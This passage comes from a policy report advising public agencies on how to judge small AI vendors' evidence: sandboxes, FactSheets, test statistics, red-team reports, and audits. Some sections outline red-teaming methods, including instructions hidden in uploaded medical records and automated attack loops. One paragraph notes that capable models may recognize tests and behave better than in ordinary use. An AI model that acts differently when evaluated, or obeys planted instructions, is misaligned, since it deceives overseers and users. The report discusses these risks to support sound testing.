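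The best evidence that sandboxes help small firms comes from finance. Britain's financial regulator has admitted firms to its sandbox in successive groups since 2016. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli and colleagues used this staggered entry to compare the change in firms' fundraising after they joined with the change at firms that had not joined. Firms that entered raised about 15 percent more capital afterward, and their probability of raising any capital rose by about 50 percent. The benefit was larger for smaller and younger firms, which investors usually know least about.

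Selection could bias the result, since firms that apply and get in may have been about to raise money anyway. Comparing early entrants with later ones helps, because both groups eventually passed the regulator's screening, but firms may still have entered just as their prospects improved. The study also covers only financial companies in one country. Most importantly, it measures investors' confidence rather than product safety. An investor may pay more for a firm because its legal position is clearer, which has little to do with how often its product harms a customer.

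The AI schemes mostly choose applicants on grounds other than strength, so admission is not a reliable signal of quality for a government buyer. The Airlock looks for products that raise unresolved regulatory questions, and Singapore's scheme expects each new test to add to the foundation's knowledge. Both might reject a reliable but routine tool for sorting claims.

Places are also scarce. The Airlock turned away 44 of 51 applicants in phase 2. Its third phase, which opened in October 2026, has funding of £1.2 million a year, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). At seven products a year, that would be about £170,000 per product, before the firms' own costs. If agencies required a sandbox place, they would exclude most small vendors for reasons unrelated to safety.

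Regulators also have reasons to want their participants to succeed. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, presents exit reports as a way to get small firms to market faster, and MHRA wants to bring innovative products to patients without unnecessary barriers. An agency with such goals may be slow to publicize a failure. MHRA did publish the TORTUS figures, which were unflattering to a product in its own program. But it has published detailed evidence on few products, and a buyer can't know how candid every regulator will be.

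A vendor will naturally present whatever document it leaves with as an endorsement. Buyers can ask for the evidence behind it:

| What the vendor presents | What it can establish | What to ask for next |
|---|---|---|
| EU written proof | The firm carried out the listed activities | The exit report |
| EU exit report | What the trial covered and what came of it | The sandbox plan, the version tested, and any material change since |
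| AI Airlock case study | How the firm explored a regulatory question, perhaps only in a workshop | Error counts from real records, with the method |
| Singapore case study | An outside firm tested the application in the way described | The results, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary |
| Another agency's USAi trial | How a model or product did on that agency's tasks | The test cases, and permission to rerun them on the vendor's current product |

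A vendor that can supply the items in the last column deserves credit for them, and so does one that produced equally good results without a sandbox.

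## Documents the vendor writes

Most small vendors will never go through a sandbox. They usually come to a sale with a document their own staff wrote about the product. These documents cost little to produce, and an agency can ask for one before it spends anything on testing, but vendors can easily fill them with reassurance.

### Model cards, system cards and declarations

Google researchers Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) first proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, as a record of one or two pages that developers would release with each trained model. They were responding to failures discovered only after the models were in use, such as face recognition that made more errors on darker-skinned women.

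An average score can hide this kind of failure, so the researchers wanted results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups. One of their sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photos. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

A model card has nine sections. The first two cover the developer, version and date, then the intended uses and the uses the developer rules out. The next five cover the factors that might affect performance (such as lighting, for photos), the measures used, the test data, the training data and the results. The last two cover ethical considerations and remaining caveats.

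A system card applies the same idea to an entire system, including the instructions and filters around the model. Developers use the two names loosely, so a buyer should check whether the tests covered the model alone or the whole system.

Other industries have long used supplier's declarations of conformity, in which a company states where a product came from and how it was tested. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed a version for AI services that covers purpose, performance, safety, security and origin. Such a declaration suits a small vendor better than a model card because the agency is buying a finished service.

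The GovAI Coalition based its FactSheet on this work. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, city staff had asked companies about privacy and data use and found them hesitant to answer. Other agencies had the same trouble. About 50 of them met in November 2023, and the coalition published the FactSheet in March 2024.

Buyers can check some fields in these documents much more easily than others:

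| Field | What it tells the buyer | How the buyer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Which product the document describes | Compare it with the version in the product's logs |
| Intended and excluded uses | Whether the vendor supports the agency's use | Compare them with the planned use |
| Training data | Which people or cases the model may handle badly | Rarely possible; test on such cases instead |
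| Test results | How often the product fails, and on what | Repeat the test, or run one on the agency's own cases |
| Known limits | When staff should distrust the output | Try those conditions on purpose |
| Human correction | Whether staff can override an output | Try it in a demonstration |
| Update procedure | Whether the product can change without the agency's consent | Compare it with the contract, then watch what happens |
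| Certifications | What an outside body has examined | Ask for the certificate and its scope |

Training data is the hardest field to check, and developers often say little about it. Even Mitchell and colleagues describe the training data only briefly in one of their two sample cards, calling it proprietary. They acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they doubt that standard formats can prevent misleading cards. They recommend using cards alongside outside audits and adversarial testing.

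### The EU's short form for small firms

Some of this paperwork will become mandatory in the EU. Under Article 11 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before putting the system on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and cover every item listed in Annex IV.

Small firms may cover those items "in a simplified manner," on a form that the European Commission must produce. They can write less about each item but can't skip any. In the original text, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49) — High-risk AI systems*, the form was for small and microenterprises. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law that took effect in July, extended it to "small mid-caps," companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise.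 A form designed for all of these companies may suit a twelve-person firm less well.

The bodies that assess high-risk products must accept the form, but the Commission doesn't appear to have published it yet, and the amendment sets no deadline. In November 2026 the Commission was still collecting comments on a different template (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). For now, a small vendor that wants to prepare has to work from Annex IV.

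The documentation that Article 11 requires is meant for regulators and assessment bodies, so an agency that wants a copy should ask for it in the contract. The requirement also takes effect late for many products. A stand-alone high-risk system on the market before December 2, 2027, is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless. A city that buys a benefits tool in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before the vendor has to document it under the Act.

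### What vendors wrote on 39 forms

The best evidence on how vendors fill in such documents comes from the United States. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the GovAI Coalition by October 2025. They also interviewed ten people who worked for governments and nine who worked for vendors, for about 20 hours in total. Eight of the nine vendor employees came from firms with 50 or fewer employees, so the interviews provide considerable evidence about small suppliers.

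Two researchers scored each form separately and then resolved the differences in their scores. They used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, and a 3 meant specific detail.

Vendors did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 forms got the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, 10 got the middle score, and seven got the top score. One vendor said only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods."

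On testing, 21 forms got the lowest score because they gave no performance results. (The count is 22 in one sentence of the paper but 21 in its detailed breakdown.) All but three of the 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no figure for it. According to the paper's table of sample answers, no form scored 3 on testing, so the remaining 18 must have scored 2.

Even the better answers left a lot out. One vendor candidly reported its chatbot's precision as 79.5 percent, against a target of 90, but a buyer couldn't tell what questions it had asked the chatbot. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so outsiders couldn't repeat the tests.

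The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether their answers were true or their products were good. The vendors had also chosen to take part in a coalition that promotes responsible AI, so a random sample might well have scored lower.

The coalition's own guidance may have contributed to the vagueness. An earlier version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, came with sample answers from a fictitious company that sells an audio classifier. Some of the answers set a good example by giving performance figures and admitting that nobody had evaluated one possible source of bias. But the sample gives the test conditions only as "X,Y,Z." Its answer on how a city can report problems describes a web portal that shows the product's "impact on transit performance," even though the product classifies audio.

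### Why the answers were thin

Many vendors treat the form as an advertisement. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, where an agency may discover a product. One vendor said it wanted "any exposure, especially for small companies." Several vendors answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time staff spend writing reports. Some buyers encourage this. A city finance specialist wanted to know how a product would solve the problem and had no interest in how it worked.

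Vendors also worry that competitors will read their answers, because public-records laws let people request documents that agencies hold. One interviewee expected anything sent to an agency to end up in "your competitor's hands." Another would not describe the company's methods because "that's our edge." The fear is reasonable for a small AI vendor, since rivals can rent the same upstream model, and the vendor's instructions to the model and its way of handling data may be most of what it owns.

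The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* includes a question about whether all training data was legally obtained and fully licensed, but some vendors don't know the answer. Firms that build on models such as GPT-4 told the researchers that they had no access to information about the model's training data or licensing. Some interviewees suggested adding a list of common upstream models for vendors to choose from, which would at least save them from guessing.

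### Conversation or compulsion

Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that agencies use the form to start a conversation with the vendor, but assess the product by other means, such as pilots, tests and independent audits. They also advise the coalition not to base a quality certification on the form alone. In TechBetter's *New research*, coauthor Ravit Dotan adds that agencies shouldn't expect a small business to reveal everything at the start.

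Even a vague answer has some value as a source of follow-up questions. For instance, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process." An agency could ask who reviews the outputs, how many they see, and how often they change one.

This advice fits the causes the study found, since people will say things in a meeting that they won't put in a public registry. But conversations require staff who know what to ask, and a small city may not have them. One interviewee worked for a city of little more than 20,000 people. Conversations also make vendors harder to compare, because each may get different questions. An agency may go easier on a vendor it already knows, and if nobody takes notes, the agency will have no record of what the vendor promised.

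The coalition's experience suggests that making disclosure mandatory isn't enough. Vendors already had to complete the form to join the coalition or sell to its members, but reviewers mainly checked that the forms were complete, so vendors didn't have to say anything informative. A law with the same open-ended questions would probably produce similar answers, and it couldn't make vendors disclose facts they don't have.

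Kuehnert and colleagues leave open whether mandatory schemes such as the EU's work better. They suggest studying New York City's law on hiring software, which is more specific about how companies must measure bias.

Requiring vendors to disclose information should work best for a few narrow facts. An agency could reject any form that leaves out the version tested, the number of test cases or the number of failures, but accept "not tested" as a complete answer. It could leave other questions for a later conversation with the vendor, as long as it writes the answers it relies on into the contract.

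### Repairing a weak answer

One of the 39 forms claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing." Suppose the vendor of a tool that summarizes disability claims had written this. An illustrative better answer might read:

In October 2026, version 3.2 of the tool, running on the upstream model's August release, summarized 300 closed disability claims that the vendor drew at random from one state agency's 2025 files. One of two former claims examiners compared each summary with the full file and passed it only if it included every fact that could change the decision and nothing false. The tool passed on 270 files (90 percent). The upstream model alone, with a one-line instruction to summarize, passed on 246 (82 percent). Of the tool's 30 failed summaries, 21 omitted a medical finding, 6 gave a wrong date and 3 included an invented fact. Fourteen of the failed summaries were of the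 40 files that contained handwriting. The vendor has not tested files in languages other than English or files longer than 400 pages.

The accuracy figure is still 90 percent, but a buyer can now estimate how often the tool will fail on its own files. The tool failed on 35 percent of the files with handwriting and about 6 percent of the others. An agency with handwriting in half its files can expect about 21 percent of summaries to fail, about twice the overall rate in the vendor's test. The comparison with the upstream model also shows that the vendor's additions cut the failures from 54 to 30.

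At 20 minutes a file, the examiners' work would take 100 hours, about as long as the larger typical tests in Singapore's pilot. A firm that can't spare that much time could check only 100 files and say so, though its figures would be less certain.

A dishonest vendor could invent every number in this answer, but it would be more likely to get caught than with its original claim of 90 percent. That claim is nearly impossible to disprove because the vendor never said what it had tested. To check this answer, the agency can ask for the 30 failed summaries or run version 3.2 on 50 handwritten files of its own. If the contract includes the answer, a false figure is also a breach of contract.

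### Documenting only what changed

A twelve-person firm that builds on another developer's model can cite that developer's model card and document its own additions. It shouldn't try to write a card for a model it didn't make. A vendor can meet OMB's minimum list by forwarding only the developer's card, so a federal agency has to ask for documentation of the vendor's additions.

| Part of the product | What the small vendor writes |
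|---|---|
| Upstream model | The exact version, the title and date of the developer's card, and any warning in it that matters for the agency's use |
| Instructions to the model | What they are meant to achieve, and when they last changed |
| Further training | What data the vendor used, or "none" |
| Records and tools | What the product can read, and what actions it can take |
| Filters | What they block, and how often they block something harmless |
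| The finished product | Test results for all of these parts working together |

The last row matters most, because the developer's own results can't show how often the finished product omits a medical finding.

The vendor must also cite the model card for the version it supplies. Mitchell and colleagues compared versions 1 and 5 of a model that scores how toxic an online comment is. Version 1 did poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian," while version 5 treated such terms much more evenly. A buyer who read about version 5 but received version 1 would have been badly misled about how the model handled these comments.

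EU law gives small vendors some help in getting information from upstream developers. Heaton (2026), in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier*, quotes the Commission as saying that makers of general-purpose models must document certain information and provide it to authorities or to companies that build on the models. When the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, the vendor of such a system and its model supplier will also have to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. The EU has added fines for breaking this rule. Even so, a twelve-person firm negotiating with one of the world's largest AI companies will probably have to accept the terms it is offered.

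A vendor sometimes adapts another company's finished AI system, rather than just its model, for a high-risk use. The original company must then share its documentation and the system's known failures, unless it has clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one. A buyer should ask about such a restriction early, because if it covers the agency's use, the vendor will have less information to pass on and a weaker case for selling the product.

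### Keeping methods confidential

Vendors could disclose more if they split their documents in two. The public part would contain the test results, the known limits and a short description of each change to the upstream model. A confidential annex would contain the methods, such as the exact instructions, the details of any further training and the filter rules. For example, a vendor might disclose publicly that it tells the model to cite a page for every medical finding, and put the exact wording in the annex.

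This works only if the agency can keep the annex confidential. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but state and local agencies follow their own states' laws, which vary. The vendor should mark the annex as confidential. Before sending it, the vendor should also get the agency to agree on how it will handle requests for the annex, including notifying the vendor and giving it time to object.

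The GovAI Coalition already restricts access to some completed forms, and an early plan for its registry included an agency-only view. Restricting access stops competitors from browsing the answers, but it doesn't exempt the answers from public-records law.

If the two sides can't agree, the vendor could show the annex on a screen without handing over a copy. The agency would have no copy to release, but it would have nothing to compare with the product after an update. Agency staff should at least note which version they saw and when.

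Agencies shouldn't let vendors put error rates, known failures or excluded uses in the annex. Competitors learn little about how a tool works by hearing that it often fails on handwriting, but an examiner who doesn't know about the failures may wrongly deny someone's claim.

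## Test results and red-team reports

A good test estimates how often a product will fail in ordinary use, so a vendor's reported error rate helps an agency only if the test resembled the agency's own work. A proposal may instead quote the upstream model's scores on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that anyone can run on any model. Some vendors also supply a red-team report, which records deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave. Red teaming looks for failures that might not appear for months in ordinary use.

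### What a benchmark score leaves out

Suppose the upstream model behind a tool that summarizes disability claims scores 92 percent on medical exam questions. Those questions are short and typed, and each has one right answer, whereas a disability file can run to hundreds of pages, with handwritten notes and two doctors who disagree. The score doesn't estimate how often the tool will leave out the finding that decides a claim. It also covers the model without the vendor's additions. The same is true of much current work on testing, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

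Benchmarks also become less informative over time. If a developer has trained a model on the questions, even by accident, the model will score higher than it would on unseen ones. Once all the leading models score near the top, the benchmark no longer shows which is better. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the EU for outside testers, tells evaluators to consider both problems and to read the questions themselves where possible.

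Even an untainted score measures performance only on the benchmark's questions, while an agency wants to know how the system will handle files nobody has summarized yet. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, show how to estimate the uncertainty in a score and the difficulty of each question. But if the benchmark consists of exam questions, these estimates can't establish how well the system summarizes disability files.

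A benchmark can still be a cheap way to reject a weak upstream model or check for common hazards. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists public benchmarks for harmful content and for resistance to hostile instructions. It lists none for biased decisions or leaks of sensitive data, because those risks depend too heavily on what the product does and which records it can access.

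### A test for one task

People who handle claims should begin by deciding what counts as a failure and how bad each kind is. For the claims tool, they might write:

| Severity | Example | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The summary includes another claimant's records | One occurrence in any test stops the purchase until the vendor fixes the cause |
| Serious | The summary omits or invents a fact that could change the decision | None in 300 files |
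| Moderate | The summary gives a wrong date that an examiner would have to correct | At most 9 in 300 files |
| Minor | The wording is clumsy | No limit, but staff record it |

IMDA advises organizations to set the pass mark before testing so that they can't change it just because a result is disappointing, though they may adjust it later if they document the reason. Some limits should be absolute, because a system that scores 99 percent can still fail dangerously in the remaining 1 percent of cases. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, offers 1,600 prompts, and its default pass mark is safe responses to 95 percent of them. But a single high-stakes failure, such as harmful specialist advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

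A limit can also be too strict. If examiners who write their own summaries miss a decisive fact in 4% of files, an agency that rejects a tool for doing so in 1% will keep the worse process. IMDA treats human performance as a reasonable minimum where no absolute limit applies. To use that standard, the agency has to measure its examiners too, preferably on the same files.

The test files should be a random sample of recent closed claims, but a random sample can include too few files of an uncommon kind. If 2 percent of claims are in Spanish, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them, and six error-free summaries are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 percent. The agency can draw extra Spanish files, as long as it reports their results separately or weights them to match their actual share of claims.

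The agency should then test the exact system it plans to buy, including the same version of the upstream model, the vendor's instructions, the filters and the connection to the records system. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* points out that a reseller or integrator may have added its own layers that change the output. If the vendor has trained the model further, that training may have weakened the developer's safeguards, so the developer's safety results may no longer apply.

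A language model's output varies from run to run, so it can summarize the same file well one day and badly the next. IMDA recommends repeating tests and looking at the worst run as well as the average. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted when NIST asked for views on its testing guidance, also raised the reliability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps.

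Testers can also check whether changing one detail changes the result. They might run 50 claims twice, altering only the claimant's name or sex. If the tool describes the same back injury as "severe" for a man and "reported" for a woman, the agency has found a bias that an overall accuracy score would probably not reveal.

### Who checks the answers

A summary can be accurate but omit important facts. IMDA suggests breaking long outputs into separate factual claims and comparing them with an expert's answer. If a tool's summary makes 20 claims, of which 19 are right, and the examiner's summary contains 25, the tool's precision (the share of its claims that are right) is 95 percent. Its completeness (the share of the expected facts that it includes) is 76 percent, and the six missing facts may include the most important one.

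Testers often use another language model for this checking, as most did in Singapore's pilot. That model can share the product's blind spots, grade inconsistently, or be biased toward longer answers, so both IMDA and NAAIMES tell testers to compare a sample of its grades with human ones.

The size and makeup of that sample matter. In an illustrative test of 2,000 summaries, 50 contain a serious failure. The grader catches 40 of those (80 percent) and wrongly flags about 20 good summaries (1 percent), for a total of about 60 flags. The reported failure rate of about 3 percent is close to the true rate of 2.5 percent, even though the grader missed ten real failures.

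An expert who rechecks 100 of the summaries the grader passed has about a 60 percent chance of finding none of the ten flawed ones. It would be more efficient to write 50 deliberately flawed summaries, mix them in, and count how many the grader catches. People should also check every summary the grader flags.

The final record should let someone else repeat the test. TAIRC recommends that agencies keep the system version, dates, inputs, scoring rules, reviewers' instructions, exclusions and bad results. The record should also include examples of the failures, with personal details removed.

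### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a tool makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of all files. The chance that it makes none in *n* independent, representative files is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* makes a clean result unlikely, and the 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean result falls to 5 percent. It works out to roughly 3 divided by *n*:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

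| Files tested with no serious failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in 50,000 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 2,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound. But an agency that has seen 300 summaries without a serious failure cannot rule out 500 such failures a year, and should decide whether it could catch or tolerate that many.

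IMDA suggests testing with at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of that size will expose common mistakes, but they can't show that serious ones are rare.

A test that finds failures also needs a range around its result. Five failures in 200 files is a rate of 2.5 percent, with an exact 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.8 to 5.7 percent. Over 50,000 cases, that is about 400 to 2,900 failures. A rival that failed on nine of 200 files might be just as good. Giving both vendors the same files makes the comparison fairer, since neither can get an easier batch.

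Small tests can also reject good products. Suppose an agency will accept a failure rate below 1 percent and therefore requires a tool to process 300 files without a failure. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent would fail this test about 78 percent of the time. With 1,000 files, the agency could allow up to four failures and still have at least a 95 percent chance of rejecting a tool with a true rate of 1 percent. The better tool would then pass about 44 percent of the time instead of 22 percent. An agency that can run the larger test should do so before rejecting a small vendor over one bad summary.

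### How a good result can mislead

The arithmetic assumes that each file is a fresh, independent example of the agency's work. Running 100 files three times still counts as testing 100 files, and 300 summaries of 30 claimants' records may share the same few difficulties. A vendor can also get a clean result by choosing easy files. Using AI-written cases instead doesn't solve this, because they may lack the contradictions and bad scans found in real claims.

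It is harder to spot when a vendor has repeated a test until it got a clean result. Suppose a tool has a true failure rate of 1 percent, and its vendor tests it on a new random set of 300 files each time. Each attempt has about a 5 percent chance of a clean result, so ten attempts have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one. The vendor could then truthfully report a clean test of 300 files. A vendor that reuses one set and fixes each error as it appears can also reach a clean result without improving the tool much on other files. Buyers should ask how many times the vendor ran the test, and rely on a final run with cases the vendor has never used.

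Capable models can sometimes recognize a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use. This affects some failures more than others. A model that recognizes a test might refuse a hostile request it would otherwise obey, but recognition won't help it read bad handwriting. Agencies can make tests harder to recognize by sending real files in their usual format through examiners' normal accounts. They can also mix closed cases into a day's live work, provided the results can't affect a real decision. If the tool does much worse in supervised use than in the test, staff should find out why before expanding its use.

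### What a red-team report should state

A red-team exercise shows which failures are possible and how much effort it takes to cause them. Testers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, so their results don't show how often the product will fail in ordinary use. If they make it fail in 30 of 100 attempts, that doesn't mean it will fail 30 percent of claimants.

Testers might write prompts meant to make the claims tool break its rules or reveal another person's file, or they might place instructions inside an uploaded medical record. They might also check whether the tool's safeguards weaken over a long conversation. IMDA also counts testing with harmless but confusing requests as red teaming, since ordinary users can cause failures by accident.

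The report should contain enough detail for a buyer to judge the search as well as the findings:

| Item | What the report should state | What the buyer can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The failures the testers looked for, and those they left out | Whether anyone tried the attacks that matter for this use |
| System version | The upstream model, instructions, filters and tools in place | Whether the findings apply to the product on offer |
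| Testers | Their skills, and whether they work for the vendor | Whether they could have recognized a serious error |
| Effort | Hours worked, or the number of automated attempts | How thoroughly anyone looked |
| Access | Whether they used the ordinary interface or could also see the instructions and filters | How much an attacker would need to know |
| Severity scale | A definition and an example for each level | Whether a "minor" finding could cost someone benefits |
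| Findings | Each failure, and how often the testers could repeat it | Which problems are reliable and which are flukes |
| Fixes | What the vendor changed, and what it chose to leave | Which risks remain |
| Retest | Whether the original attacks and variations on them still work | Whether the fix did more than block one wording |

The vendor can keep the exact wording of successful attacks in a confidential annex, since publishing it could help an attacker.

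"No problems found" means little unless the vendor also states how much testing it did. Suppose 60 of every 100 products like this one have no serious flaw, and the other 40 each have one that a skilled tester finds after an average of 40 hours, with the same chance in every hour. If a product has a flaw, eight hours of testing would find it only 18 percent of the time, so a clean report would raise the chance that the product has none from 60 to about 65 percent. After 80 clean hours, the chance would be about 92 percent. A vendor that reports no problems but omits the hours could have done either amount of testing, or could have just had an employee try the tool briefly.

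### Why testers disagree

Two competent teams can test the same product and reach different conclusions. They may phrase requests differently, and NAAIMES warns that a poorly suited prompt can make a model look less capable than it is. In a safety test, such a prompt could make a product look less dangerous than it is. Testers may also disagree over what counts as a failure. IMDA notes that people disagree about subjective harms, and it favors simple scales because reviewers apply them more consistently. A vendor can measure this disagreement with little effort by having two people separately grade the same 50 outputs and reporting how often their grades differ.

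The variation persists when outsiders do the testing. An independent tester has less reason to hide a bad result, but TAIRC observes that independence can't make a weak test adequate. For red teaming, IMDA recommends choosing people to suit the purpose. A claims tool might need a former examiner who would notice a missing diagnosis, a specialist in AI security, and someone who has applied for benefits. An examiner alone may not think to hide an instruction in a file, and a security specialist may miss a wrong disability date in a fluent summary.

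If two teams test the same system without seeing each other's results, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40 percent, so its eight flaws may be about 40 percent of the total. That suggests about 20 flaws, of which the teams have found 14. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, so the estimate of 20 is more likely to be too low than too high.

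### Automated attackers

Software can now do part of the red team's work. An AI model writes a request, reads the product's reply, scores how close the product came to misbehaving, and revises the request. This repeats until the product misbehaves or the software reaches its limit. A small firm can therefore test far more variations than its staff could write themselves.

The testing company Prism Eval used this method on Changi Airport's customer service chatbot in 2025, during Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot. According to IMDA, the airport and the testers chose six priority categories, including misinformation, social engineering and hate. The software adapted its attacks to the chatbot's replies. IMDA says future tests would benefit from more attacks specific to the chatbot's setting. Prism Eval has since made the tool open source. The judge in such a system is also a language model,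 so people need to confirm at least the serious findings.

The British firm Advai tested CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspected scams on WhatsApp. Advai started with public collections of attacks, including 300 samples from one and 100 from another, and used the results to plan 386 handwritten prompts. These included doctored content and subtle imitations of scams. IMDA reports that the public collections gave broad coverage, but that tests written for the setting were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate. A small vendor could likewise start with free attack collections and save its staff's time for attacks that only someone who knows the work would think of.

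### Testing on a small budget

A small firm should first narrow down what it tests. CREX, a startup whose software produces carbon reports for hotels, didn't know where to begin. It listed how customers used the product and settled on three main risks: wrong emissions figures, people manipulating the tool into reporting zero emissions, and leaks of clients' data. Writing the list required no special software and gave the company a basis for planning its tests.

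Free tools can then run many of the tests. Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, both come with many public benchmarks. The foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to run a Moonshot test for data leaks. The vendor connects its product, selects the test, chooses a model to act as judge and sets the number of prompts. Moonshot then produces a report with a grade from A to E. A buyer should ask for the detailed results, because an A on 20 prompts is much weaker evidence than an A on 500.

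AI can also help write test cases. Given 50 real questions, a model can add misspellings, change the order of facts, or rewrite each question as an anxious claimant might ask it. These variations help find weaknesses, but they don't count as independent cases, so 50 questions with ten variations each can't support the claims that 500 real questions could.

A twelve-person firm might spend 60 hours on a first round of testing. It could spend eight hours defining failures, 34 having a claims examiner check 100 summaries, ten running automated attacks and eight writing up the results. At an illustrative $150 an hour, the round would cost $9,000, plus a charge for running the models that is usually modest. If the examiner found no failures in the 100 summaries, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3 percent. That may be low enough for a tool that helps staff find old files, but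 it is far too high for one that influences benefits decisions.

### Letting the buyer hold the test

The agency can add much stronger evidence with a held-back test set. It might draw 500 closed files and remove or replace personal details where it can. The vendor gets 100 for practice, so a small firm doesn't fail because it misunderstood the file format. The agency keeps the other 400, runs the final version of the product on 300 of them, and saves 100 for checking fixes.

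Afterward, the agency can tell the vendor how many summaries failed and why without handing over the files. If the vendor needs to see a failed file to fix the problem, the agency should move that file to the practice set and replace it. Otherwise the vendor could gradually learn the whole test.

An agency can't easily keep its test files secret when the product runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor can see every file the agency submits. The agency could run the product in an environment it controls instead. If that isn't possible, it can forbid the vendor to keep or inspect the files, and it can use new files in the next test.

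A held-back set can still be a bad test if staff choose unusual files or the "correct" summaries contain mistakes. The vendor should be able to challenge individual grades, and an examiner from outside the project should decide disputes. That would give a small firm some protection without revealing the remaining files.

### Federal help with testing

In March 2026, GSA signed an agreement on testing for USAi with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI would supply tools and advice on methods, help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, and support hands-on tests within real federal workflows. The two agencies also promised guidelines and checklists that others could use for their own purchases. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) also mentions tools for measuring performance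 after deployment.

A common checklist could save small vendors a good deal of money. A firm selling to three agencies may now face three different requests for test results. With shared definitions, it could reuse much of the work.

NIST has published several related items in 2026 but doesn't present them as products of the agreement. CAISI released draft advice on automated benchmarks in January, two months before the signing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests as "only beginning to emerge." In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposed a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organization's own goals. NIST took comments on it until October 6. Bracken reported that by late October, GSA's Ryan Palmer was also working on standard telemetry,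 the automatic records of how systems run. Consistent records would help agencies compare how products perform in use.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which started in July, comes closest to a shared held-back test. An organization supplies a private dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data without releasing it. An agency could contribute past claims and learn how leading models handle them, without developers being able to train on the files. NIST hopes to eventually cover hundreds of tasks and datasets and to accept sensitive unclassified government data (NIST, 2026).

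Most small vendors won't be able to benefit from the program for some time. It opened with results from one model on three tests, which NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists as image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. It will accept very few additions in its first phase. It also publishes scores under each model's name, which may discourage a small firm that fears an early bad result. The program tests only models, so an agency would still have to test the finished claims tool.

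## Third-party audits and certificates

An agency that can't test a finished product itself may want an outsider to check the vendor's results. In a third-party audit, an organization that neither sells nor buys the product examines it against stated criteria. But vendors use "audited" and "certified" loosely, and some of the documents they cite have little to do with how often an AI product gives wrong answers.

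### The parts of an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what auditors of the most advanced AI developers should examine and how. An audit of a small vendor has the same basic parts.

Suppose the vendor of a tool that summarizes disability claims states that at most 1 percent of its summaries omit a fact that could change a decision, and that its staff retest the tool whenever the upstream model changes. The auditor can use these statements as criteria. The scope might be version 3.2 of the tool, as used on English-language claims since September. The auditor needs access to the vendor's test files and grades, the product's logs, the instructions to the model, and the employees who ran the tests.

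The auditor then compares the dates of upstream changes with the dates of the retests to see whether staff really repeat the test. To check the error rate, the auditor might regrade 50 of the vendor's 300 test summaries, which would take about 17 hours at 20 minutes each. If the vendor wrongly passed 30 of the 300, a random 50 will almost certainly include at least one. If it wrongly passed only three, the chance is about 42 percent. A light audit can therefore expose a vendor that invented its results, but it could easily miss one that hid a few serious failures. If three failures would decide the purchase, the auditor should regrade all 300.

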